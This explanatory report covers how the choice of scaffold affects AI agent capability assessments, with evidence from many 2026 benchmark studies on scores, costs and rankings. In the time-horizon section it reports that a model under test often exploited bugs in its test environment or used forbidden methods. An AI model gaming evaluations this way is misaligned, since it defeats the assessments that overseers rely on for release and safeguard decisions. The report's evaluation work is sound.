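# Choosing scaffolds when assessing the capabilities of AI agents

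## Agents, scaffolds and capability assessments

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions on a computer, observing the results, and continuing until it finishes or reaches a usage limit. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text, so a second program, the scaffold, gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), therefore defines an agent as a model plus its harness, another word for the scaffold.

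A capability assessment tests what an AI system can do, to inform a decision such as whether to release a model or which safeguards to add. An assessment of an agent always runs the model inside some scaffold, and the same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. The assessor therefore has to choose a scaffold, partly by judging what the test is for.

### From language model to agent

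Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The initial training, on a very large body of text, teaches it to predict what comes next. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from work after the initial training. They use "post-training" more broadly than this report does, including the extra computing power a model may use while it produces an answer.

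The most important ability an agent needs from post-training is making tool calls, which are pieces of output in a fixed format that the scaffold can recognise and execute. Older models were bad at this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a version of GPT-3 run as an agent got the format wrong even after a reminder of the correct syntax. GPT-4o got the format right, but in one run it wrote a script into a file one line at a time, using a separate command for each line. On the same task, o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, edited files without trouble.

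### One short run

Suppose a calendar program has a function that returns the number of days in a month, and one of the program's tests fails. A user asks an agent to fix it.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, puts the user's request last, after general instructions, a list of tools, a note on which files the agent may change and the name of the current folder. The model responds with a tool call to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the output to the end of the prompt. The output shows that 41 tests passed and one failed because the function returned 28 days for February 2000 instead of the expected 29.

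The scaffold queries the model again with the longer prompt. The model issues a command to search for the function, then one to read the file that contains it. The code treats every century year as an ordinary year, omitting the rule that years divisible by 400 are leap years. The model issues an edit that adds the rule, then a command to rerun the tests, and all 42 pass. The model ends with a message that describes the fix or, in an assessment, submits its work to a program that scores it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to its coding agent, gives the same order of steps.

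In this run, the model proposes actions and the scaffold carries them out, so the model never accesses files directly. The model also remembers nothing between queries, so Codex resends the whole history each time, with the old prompt as the exact beginning of the new one. A weakness in the scaffold can therefore look like a weakness in the model. For example, if the scaffold had cut off the test output before the line about February 2000, the model would have had to guess.

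### The parts of a scaffold

The system prompt contains standing instructions on how to call the tools, how to work, and when to stop and ask. Some prompts are a few lines long and others take up several pages. Codex ships with separate instructions for particular OpenAI models.

Tools determine which actions the model can take. A command line is enough for much software work, since almost anything on a computer can be started from it. Codex adds web search, a tool for writing and updating a plan, and any tools the user connects. Scaffolds also restrict actions. Codex runs its command line in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network, and Claude Code in some modes asks the user before it edits files.

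An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill its model's context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one query. Tokens are the short chunks of text, often parts of words, that models read and write. When the history grows past a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. Claude Code writes a summary that keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

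A scaffold can also start helper agents, which are extra copies of a model that do part of the work. In Claude Code, each helper has its own context window and returns only a summary, so a search through fifty files doesn't have to fill the main agent's window. Other scaffolds use extra copies of the model to propose several possible actions and choose among them.

Finally, a scaffold needs a stopping rule. Codex hands control back to the user as soon as the model produces a message without a tool call. An assessment usually has no user to take over, so the run continues until the model submits an answer or exhausts its token budget, the amount of text that the agent may process before the scaffold stops it. These budgets can be large. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, began one set of tests with a budget of 8 million tokens for each run of Claude Opus 4.5.

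### Four designs: ReAct, Triframe, Codex and Claude Code

ReAct is the plainest of the four. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts with an agent that chooses from a set of actions A, and enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is everything that can be written in language. An action from L is called a thought. A thought doesn't change the outside world or return a result. It is only added to the text that the model reads at its next step, and it can record a plan, a correction or a fact worth remembering. A run then alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. METR's version is a bare loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Yao and colleagues noticed a characteristic failure in which the model gets stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

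Triframe does much more work than ReAct before each action. According to Kwa and colleagues, the model writes a plan, then proposes three commands based on the plan and three that are not, which makes the ideas more varied. It scores each of the six proposals twice, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the command with the highest average. At the start of the calendar task, for example, a command to run all the tests might score 2 and 1, and a command to rewrite the function without reading it might score −1 and −2, so the tests would run first. Each action takes a plan, six proposals and twelve scores, where ReAct needs one response. METR first developed Triframe for o1-preview but now regards it as suited to reasoning models in general.

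Codex is close to ReAct in structure, with a single loop in which the model takes one action after another. Its additions include a better tool for editing files, automatic shortening of long histories and a much more elaborate prompt, which includes an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

Claude Code also has a simple main loop and an elaborate prompt. Its main agent can start helpers at any point to search code or plan the next steps, whereas Triframe calls extra copies of the model before every action. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so that the user can undo the change.

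OpenAI and Anthropic have tuned these two scaffolds for their own models, while METR has not optimised ReAct or Triframe for any one developer's models. When METR compared the scaffolds on its own tasks, it found no clear advantage for the tuned ones.

### Elicitation and the decisions that depend on it

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, and choosing a scaffold is one part of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also includes prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to tools, generating several answers and picking the best, and having copies of a model criticise one another. Testers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the kind of task being tested. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with better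 elicitation. Nobody can measure this gap directly, because nobody knows what the best possible elicitation would achieve.

How much elicitation a model gets depends on how much time testers have. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of the two models they worked on hardest, and gave the others the same scaffolds with minor changes at most. They describe their results as a reasonable lower bound. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current procedure. Testers first use a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and repair spurious failures, which come from easily fixed faults in the setup or in the model's habits. They then run the agent on a larger test set and report that score. Keeping the two sets separate matters because a scaffold tuned on the test tasks could score well on them but poorly on others.

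Many leading developers have committed to using capability assessments to decide which protections their models need. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models of that family as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as "High" in AI self-improvement. OpenAI then fitted the safeguards to each model's profile. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Assessments also inform governments, which is part of the purpose of the AI Security Institute's work. The institute says its priority is to avoid underestimating dangerous capabilities, since a skilled or malicious user might find an ability that the testers missed.

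### The time horizon

Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from METR and uses a measure called the time horizon. It expresses an agent's ability as the length of task it can do, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. This is easier to interpret than a score such as 60%, which means little to someone who does not know how hard the tasks are.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task several times, currently six. Success becomes rarer as the human time grows longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

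p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds and t is the human time for the task. The values of h and β are chosen to best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the success rate falls around that point. If β is 1, with natural logarithms, the formula reduces to p = h / (h + t). An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about that ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% and 50% horizons were roughly 15 and 59 minutes.

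Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours. It also does not mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

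A time horizon measures a model in a particular scaffold, although people speak of it as the model's. Changing the scaffold could matter a good deal. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a scaffold that doubled an agent's horizon would be equivalent to more than four months of progress.

The measure becomes unreliable for the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version of the test would take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. It now treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Cheating also makes horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden methods. Counting those runs as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours,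 leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR also thinks the wording of the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

### The three choices

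An assessor can use a minimal scaffold, a simple loop with a command line, little prompting and no tuning for a particular model. A production scaffold is the one a developer ships to users with the model, such as Claude Code or Codex. The strongest known elicitation is the best performance anyone has reached through a documented, serious effort across several methods, and it gives a lower bound on what is possible. Which should an assessor use when a decision about release or safeguards depends on the result?

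## How much the scaffold changes a score

In 2026, several groups measured how much the scaffold changes a score by running the same models on the same tasks in different scaffolds. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to 39 points. Most of the disagreement between these results has traceable causes.

### The score as a function of model, scaffold and budget

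Let S(m, s, b) be the average share of a given set of tasks that model m completes in scaffold s with token budget b. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) includes the remaining budget in the information a scaffold works with, so a scaffold can react to a shrinking budget well before it runs out.

With the tasks and the budget fixed, an assessor might want any of these quantities:

- The common-scaffold score is S(m, s₀, b), where s₀ is one scaffold used for every model. Testers often choose a minimal scaffold as s₀, though any scaffold can play the part.
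- The production score is S(m, sₘ, b), where sₘ is the production scaffold for model m.
- The best-observed score is the maximum of S(m, s, b) over all the scaffolds s that the testers tried.

In *Just a Wrapper?*, an analysis of the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also recommend testing only with the scaffold people will actually use if the goal is to predict typical performance, and running several scaffolds and taking the best if the goal is to find a system's maximum ability.

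Like the strongest known elicitation, the best-observed score is only a lower bound, since one more scaffold could raise it. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express a model's score in each scaffold as a percentage of the highest score it reached in any scaffold they tested. This percentage could be just as high if every scaffold in the comparison were poor.

The choice of quantity can decide which model looks stronger. Here is an invented example with two models:

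| Model | Common scaffold | Developer's own scaffold | Best observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| B | 52% | 70% | 70% |

Model A leads model B by 8 points in the common scaffold, but B leads by 6 when each runs in its own. B gains 14 points more than A from the change, which is more than A's original lead. A ranking reverses whenever the trailing model's extra gain exceeds the original gap, so reversals are more likely between models with similar scores.

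Mixing the columns makes the comparison even less reliable, because someone who takes A's score from one publication and B's from another could find A ahead by 12 points or B ahead by 10. The choice of scaffold can also affect safeguards. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 65% or more, tests in the common scaffold would not trigger them for either model, although the system that B's users get would score well above 65%.

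### How far scores move

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports one of the more careful experiments, with predictions registered before the data came in. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and a program checks the short answers. Starace ran five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds.

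One scaffold was a ReAct loop. In another, called planner-actor-rater, the model takes turns in three roles: it plans the next steps, carries them out with tools, then judges the answer and either accepts it or sends it back. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without any tools and then follows that plan in a fresh conversation. These are the shares of Level 2 questions that each model answered correctly, counting crashed runs as failures:

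| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds ranges from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Haiku. Starace's headline figure is larger, 28 points for Opus, because it excludes runs that failed when the test software could not handle an error code from Anthropic's servers. Excluding those runs raises Opus's score to 84% in planner-actor-rater and leaves it at 56% in ReAct.

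The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points. The error occurred in runs long enough for the scaffold to drop earlier web addresses from the conversation. Long runs tend to come from hard questions, so leaving them out inflates the scores of the scaffolds that had the errors.

A bigger problem with attributing the 28 points to planning is that the ReAct scaffold also had different tools. Starace took it unchanged from a public library of tests, and it had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' web search tool, and no text editor. Planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, and Opus's scores on the two differ by only 4 points in the table and by about 1 point without the crashed runs. So most of the gain for Opus could come from the tools. But tools can't explain the differences between those same two scaffolds for Haiku and Gemini, which are 20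 and 11 points, in opposite directions.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. On Level 1 the Claude models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus once crashed runs are excluded. On Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the strongest of the three, gained the most. Starace rejected the prediction, but the tool problem also affects the Claude models' Level 2 gaps, so the case for rejecting it is weaker than it looks.

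Other evidence points the other way. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as updating records and preparing the documents that depend on them. A program checks the files the agent leaves behind and gives partial credit for each finished part. Models with higher average scores tended to have scores that varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76). The pattern is weaker for complete success. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, yet its share of tasks with full credit ranged from 23% to 32% depending on the scaffold.

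For nine of the ten models, the average score differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst scaffolds. The tenth, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. No scaffold was best for all ten models. Six of the seven scaffolds came first for at least one model, and OpenAI's own Codex did not come first for any of the three GPT-5.6 models.

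Some experiments found much smaller differences between scaffolds. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 three times in each of three open-source scaffolds and graded the results against checklists that average 150 items. Opus scored between 52.9 and 53.2 depending on the scaffold, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. The standard deviation between runs was up to 1.5 points, so the 0.3-point gap for Opus is indistinguishable from zero and the 2.2-point gap for GPT-5.2 is modest at best.

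Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small gaps between scaffolds. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen solved 48%, 50% and 50% of them respectively, and MiniMax solved 38%, 46% and 46%. The largest gap was 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18.

### How far costs move

Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task with Qwen, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. The ratio was about the same with MiniMax. They conclude that the scaffold affects an agent's token use far more than its success rate.

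It is plausible that Goose uses fewer tokens than OpenCode, but a ratio of 40 is probably too high. Goose solved 48% of the tasks with Qwen, so 28,000 tokens per solved task means about 13,500 per attempt. Its attempts averaged 18 turns, which leaves about 750 tokens per turn. A scaffold normally resends the whole conversation at every turn, and 750 tokens would barely hold the instructions. The same calculation gives OpenCode about 26,000 tokens per turn, which is believable. Goose reports only a single total, which may well leave out text it has already sent. Vats and Golev themselves name differences in token counting as one possible cause of the gap. In Harness-Bench, Goose used 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode 331,000, averaged over all the models, a ratio of about 1.3.

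Better-controlled comparisons still show real differences between scaffolds. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) computed costs from each run's tokens at the developer's list price. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive of three scaffolds cost less than 10% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable improvement. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts with that model, at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode passed 36, at 1.36 yuan.

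Liu and Han attribute a scaffold's token use to the instructions and tool descriptions it sends with every step, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. A scaffold with short instructions can still use more tokens if the model takes more steps. The minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent sends about 800 tokens of instructions and Claude Code sends 16,600, but with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens.

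The scaffold also affects how long a task takes. In Lau and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 took about 16 minutes per task in OpenCode and nearly 30 in OpenHands, where it scored slightly lower.

Gundlach and colleagues found the largest cost gaps. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to one built for a particular benchmark could give the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch would be worth roughly two years of progress. The figure comes from curves showing the lowest price at which each scaffold reaches a given accuracy with any model in the data, so the two scaffolds being compared may be using different models.

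### Rankings that change in real results

*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, reports scores for eight models in two scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved the score by 1.2 points on average, but Grok-4.5 rose from 40.8% to 48.3% and overtook GLM-5.2. Its gain was the only one of the eight changes that remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. An average change near zero can therefore hide a model for which the choice of scaffold matters.

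Other reversals are less certain. In Starace's table, GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 7 points under ReAct and trails it by 4 under planner-then-executor, but 4 points on 86 questions could be luck. In Harness-Bench, Kimi-K3 scores 9.5 points below GPT-5.6 Luna in Claude Code and 2.6 above it in OpenCode, based on a single run of each. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a test of compliance with banking rules, one model ranks first in one scaffold and last in another, but the confidence intervals overlap.

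Gundlach and colleagues measured, across whole leaderboards, how often models keep their order when the scaffold changes. On GAIA, two models picked at random had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order when both moved from the leaderboard's general scaffold to a specialised research one, compared with 50% if the order were random. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the order mostly held. On CORE-Bench, the ranking partly reversed between one pair of scaffolds.

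Changing the scaffold does not always reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.6 in all three of Lau and colleagues' scaffolds, by 1.5 to 3.8 points.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Gundlach and colleagues took scores for 18 models on several agent benchmarks and used a regression to explain the differences. Price and benchmark alone accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the scaffold's identity to the regression improved the fit more than adding the model's identity did. They conclude that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do.

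In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result. They ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks, and the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for the model. Wang and colleagues report a result between the two. They tested five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, and attribute about a quarter of the variation to the scaffold and its interaction with the model.

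The invented table shows how these can all be right, if we treat "own scaffold" as a single scaffold. The four scores average 61.5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 171. Models A and B average 62 and 61, so the difference between models accounts for 1 of the 171. The two scaffold columns average 56 and 67, which accounts for 121. The remaining 49 is the interaction, the variation due to particular pairings of model and scaffold. The scaffold therefore explains 71% of the variation, and the model less than 1%.

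Adding a weak model C that scores 20% and 24% raises the model's share of the variation to 92% and lowers the scaffold's to 5%, although nothing about A or B has changed. The scaffold's share depends as much on which models and scaffolds a study includes as on the effect of scaffolds themselves. In a study of similar models and very different scaffolds, the scaffold will account for most of the variation.

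The unit of analysis also matters. Dan and colleagues analyzed the outcomes of individual attempts, and 97% of the variation came from task difficulty or chance. Wang and colleagues first averaged over tasks, which removes most of that variation. In Dan and colleagues' figures, the scaffold and its interaction with the model account for about a fifth of the variation that remains once the task and chance components are excluded. This is close to the quarter that Wang and colleagues found, so most of the apparent hundredfold disagreement disappears.

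An assessor's decision depends on how many points a particular model's score could rise, so the share of variation is a poor guide.

### Weak baselines and the type of task

A gap between two scaffolds can arise because one is good or because the other is bad. Gundlach and colleagues measure most of their gains against the leaderboard's general scaffold, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, including a web search. They warn that their results depend on that choice, and that many scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on the same leaderboard, and a bad scaffold probably explains some of that. The specialised scaffolds may also lead partly because they were tuned on the benchmarks used to measure them.

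A poor connection between scaffold and benchmark can lower a score more than poor scaffold design. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Someone who saw only the lower score would have blamed the scaffold or the model. Scaffolds that are all competent and properly connected tend to give similar results. When Liu and Han compared Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent on 445 software tasks, the average difference across four models was 0.2 points.

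The choice of scaffold also affects scores less when tasks are very easy or very hard for the model. Two of the three models that Dan and colleagues tested solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, and their scores varied by only 0.9 and 1.7 points between scaffolds. The score of the weakest model, Inkling, varied by 7.5 points. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma4-26B completed 49% of their questions about long patient histories in one scaffold and 77% in another, but scored about 1% or below on clinical data workflows in both.

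The patient histories were too long to fit in the model's context window, so the agent had to find the right passage in a set of files. A scaffold's search tools and memory ought to matter for this kind of work. They are less necessary for repairing a bug in a modest code base, since a model that can run commands can search and test for itself. Grading also affects how much the scaffold changes a score. Lau and colleagues' checklists spread each score over some 150 items, so a scaffold that causes an error in one formula barely changes the average, while on GAIA one wrong answer loses all credit for the question.

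### Small samples and unequal budgets

Many published score differences between scaffolds could be due to luck. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by 26.7 points. The comparison used 15 tasks, each attempted once, so the difference is four tasks.

Liu and Han tested whether changing the scaffold alters more results than rerunning the same one. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. One of their larger comparisons, which used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, shows that a single run can mislead. Three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another on the first run, but on the second, one trailed another by 3.4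 points, a statistically significant difference by the usual test.

The 13% disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of the noise in a score. If a task succeeds with probability p, two runs disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p), so a 13% rate implies that p(1 − p) averages 0.065. Over 45 tasks, the standard deviation of a run's score is then √(0.065/45), or about 3.8 points. If three scaffolds are equally good, the highest of their three scores will exceed the true score by about 0.85 standard deviations on average, which here is more than 3 points. A tester who picks the highest-scoring scaffold should therefore run it again before reporting its score.

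Budgets also differ between scaffolds even when the tester tries to keep them equal. Vats and Golev stopped Goose and OpenHands after 40 turns, but they could not set a turn limit in OpenCode, so they used a 15-minute time limit instead. Between 12% and 29% of OpenCode's runs went past 40 turns. The definition of a turn also varies, since some scaffolds call the model several times in one turn.

Other scaffolds use more resources because of how they work. On GAIA's Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and planner-then-executor averaged 6.4. In Harness-Bench, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the scaffold Nanobot made 38 requests per task, while the other six made between 9 and 15. Nanobot's run cost three times as much as OpenClaw's and earned full credit less often, 25% of the time against 31%. So a comparison with no limit on b is between S(m, s, b) and S(m, s′, b′), and a higher score could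 come from the scaffold or from the resources used. With a tight limit, a scaffold that uses more resources would run out first and look worse than it is.

### Fit between model and scaffold

The remaining cause is that some models work badly with some scaffolds, often for mundane reasons. Qwen's collapse in Goose is the clearest case. Yao, Tan and colleagues inspected 261 of its Goose runs and found 69 calls to tools that did not exist. In 68 of those calls, Qwen was trying to read a file with a tool that had a name like "read". OpenCode has such a tool, and Qwen made no such errors there. In Goose, models are meant to open text files from the command line. Other models adapted, but Qwen often failed to resume the task even after it found another way to open the file.

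Qwen3.8-27B did best with OpenCode in Harness-Bench, but when Liu and Han ran the same model on 445 software tasks, OpenCode trailed Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent by 8 to 9 points. Their records suggest this happened because the model sometimes writes a response so long that it hits the output limit. Claude Code then prompts it to continue, but OpenCode does not, and 33 of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way failed. With a higher limit, OpenCode succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts on the affected tasks, up from 86, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yao, Tan and colleagues had set the limit to the maximum each model supports, which may be why OpenCode did so well in their test. The two studies also used different tasks, but the output limit may well explain most of the disagreement.

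Another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did better in OpenCode on the 45 hard tasks. It passed 27 in each of two runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set of 445 tasks, its scores in the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) likewise reports that the best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models varied by benchmark.

These mismatches matter a great deal to anyone who tests a model in only one scaffold. In Goose, Qwen appears able to do a quarter of the work, when it can do about two thirds. But missing tools and cut-off responses cause spurious failures, and a tester who reads the transcripts of failed runs has a good chance of finding these problems. Once they are fixed, the scaffold's remaining effect on scores seems fairly small.

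Yao, Tan and colleagues tested how much it helps to match the scaffold to the model. They chose the best scaffold for each model on one part of their tasks and then scored those choices on the rest. Compared with using a single scaffold for all ten models, this raised the share of tasks with full credit by 2.5 to 2.7 points and changed the average score by at most 0.14 points. Both changes are far smaller than the gap of 5 to 9.5 points between a typical model's best and worst scaffold. Part of that gap is noise from single runs, and part comes from scaffolds that do badly with almost every model, such as Nanobot, which came last with six of the ten.

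## Testing with a minimal scaffold

Several widely used leaderboards run models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python. The model writes one Bash command per turn. mini-SWE-agent has no separate tools for reading, searching or editing files, and it does not shorten the conversation history when it gets long.

Supporters of testing agents with a minimal scaffold argue that using a single scaffold makes models comparable over time. They also argue that a simple scaffold is cheap, easy to inspect, and less tuned to the test tasks, and that well-trained models no longer need much more.

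### The range of minimal scaffolds

Testers use the word "minimal" for quite different programs. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a study of scaffolds that improve themselves, starts from a loop even barer than mini-SWE-agent. The model gets two sentences saying that it can use a command line, then the task and the steps for submitting an answer. Its instructions don't mention running tests or checking its work. The study uses mini-SWE-agent as its example of what a careful human designer can achieve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) instead uses mini-SWE-agent as its minimal scaffold and OpenCode as the full product.

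mini-SWE-agent itself also varies between tests. Dan and colleagues had it kill any command that ran for more than 30 seconds, while *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild programs from scratch, allowed three minutes. The ProgramBench setup also warns the agent to wrap up and make sure its program compiles when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain. That is real help, because an agent that runs out of time halfway through an edit may leave a program that doesn't compile.

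The loop also works outside software. *You don't need long context* (2026) adapts it to other tasks by rewriting the instructions for each benchmark, including the available commands, the procedure and the answer format. A scaffold with minimal tools can therefore still give detailed guidance, so two scores from "a minimal scaffold" are comparable only if the prompts, time limits and warnings match.

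### Comparing models over time

ProgramBench uses mini-SWE-agent because that scaffold has no hand-made tools or prompts that could favour particular models, and concludes that differences in score come directly from the models. A small scaffold is also easy to keep unchanged. Liu and Han used one version of mini-SWE-agent throughout their experiments, but their Claude Code runs span several releases. They cite a finding that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day.

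However, an unchanged scaffold can still favour one model over another. Let M(m) be the best score that model m could reach in any scaffold with budget b, and let g(m) = M(m) − S(m, s₀, b) be the amount by which the common scaffold s₀ falls short of it. For models A and B,

S(A, s₀, b) − S(B, s₀, b) = [M(A) − M(B)] − [g(A) − g(B)].

The measured difference between two models is accurate only if the scaffold understates both models' capabilities by the same amount. Keeping s₀ fixed doesn't ensure that. If a new model has unusual habits, g could be much larger for it than for its predecessors, and a chart of scores over time would understate progress.

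One of Liu and Han's experiments suggests that even a very simple loop can affect how much a model's thinking appears to help. They ran the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 45 hard software tasks, twice with thinking (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) switched on and twice with it off. In mini-SWE-agent, switching it off cut the number of successes from 28 in 90 attempts to 18. In Claude Code and OpenCode, the success rate rose slightly, by 2 and 3 points. A tester using only mini-SWE-agent would conclude that thinking raises this model's success rate by 11 points, while one using only Claude Code would conclude that it doesn't help. The sample is small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bare loop is neutral.

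Training can also bias the comparison. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. If some developers train their models in simple command-line loops and others train theirs in their own products, the first group's models will have an advantage in mini-SWE-agent that has little to do with general ability.

### Cost and openness to inspection

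A scaffold of a hundred lines of code takes little work to set up and maintain, and it has fewer parts that can fail in an unfamiliar environment. OpenCode downloads its search program when it first needs it, which doesn't work without internet access, so Liu and Han had to install the program in advance. Dan and colleagues lost 13 attempts because OpenCode and another scaffold, Pi, gave the agent a different version of the JavaScript runtime from the one the grading program used.

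A minimal scaffold doesn't always save tokens or money. With Kimi K3, Dan and colleagues measured 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. Their 30-second limit on commands may account for some of this, since the model has to run longer commands in the background and keep checking on them. With HY4-Preview, another open model, Liu and Han paid 4.13 yuan per attempt in mini-SWE-agent, 2.86 in Claude Code and 2.41 in OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent was again the most expensive when they repeated the runs. But with GLM-5.3-Flash, mini-SWE-agent cost about half as much as Claude Code.

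The claim about inspection holds up better. Anyone can read all of mini-SWE-agent and every message it sends. Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions do not appear in its run records, so Liu and Han had to estimate their length by subtracting the length of the task description from that of the first request. They plan to release complete records of the mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode runs, but only the tool calls and their results for Claude Code. A tester with a complete record has a much better chance of explaining an odd score.

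### Tuning to the test tasks

Guo and colleagues warn that a specialised scaffold may overfit, gaining points only on the benchmark it was tuned for. METR's separate test set guards against this. A short loop leaves less room for such tuning but doesn't rule it out. mini-SWE-agent's prompt describes a software engineering workflow, and John Yang, who co-wrote mini-SWE-agent, also co-wrote SWE-bench, the benchmark testers most often use to compare coding scaffolds.

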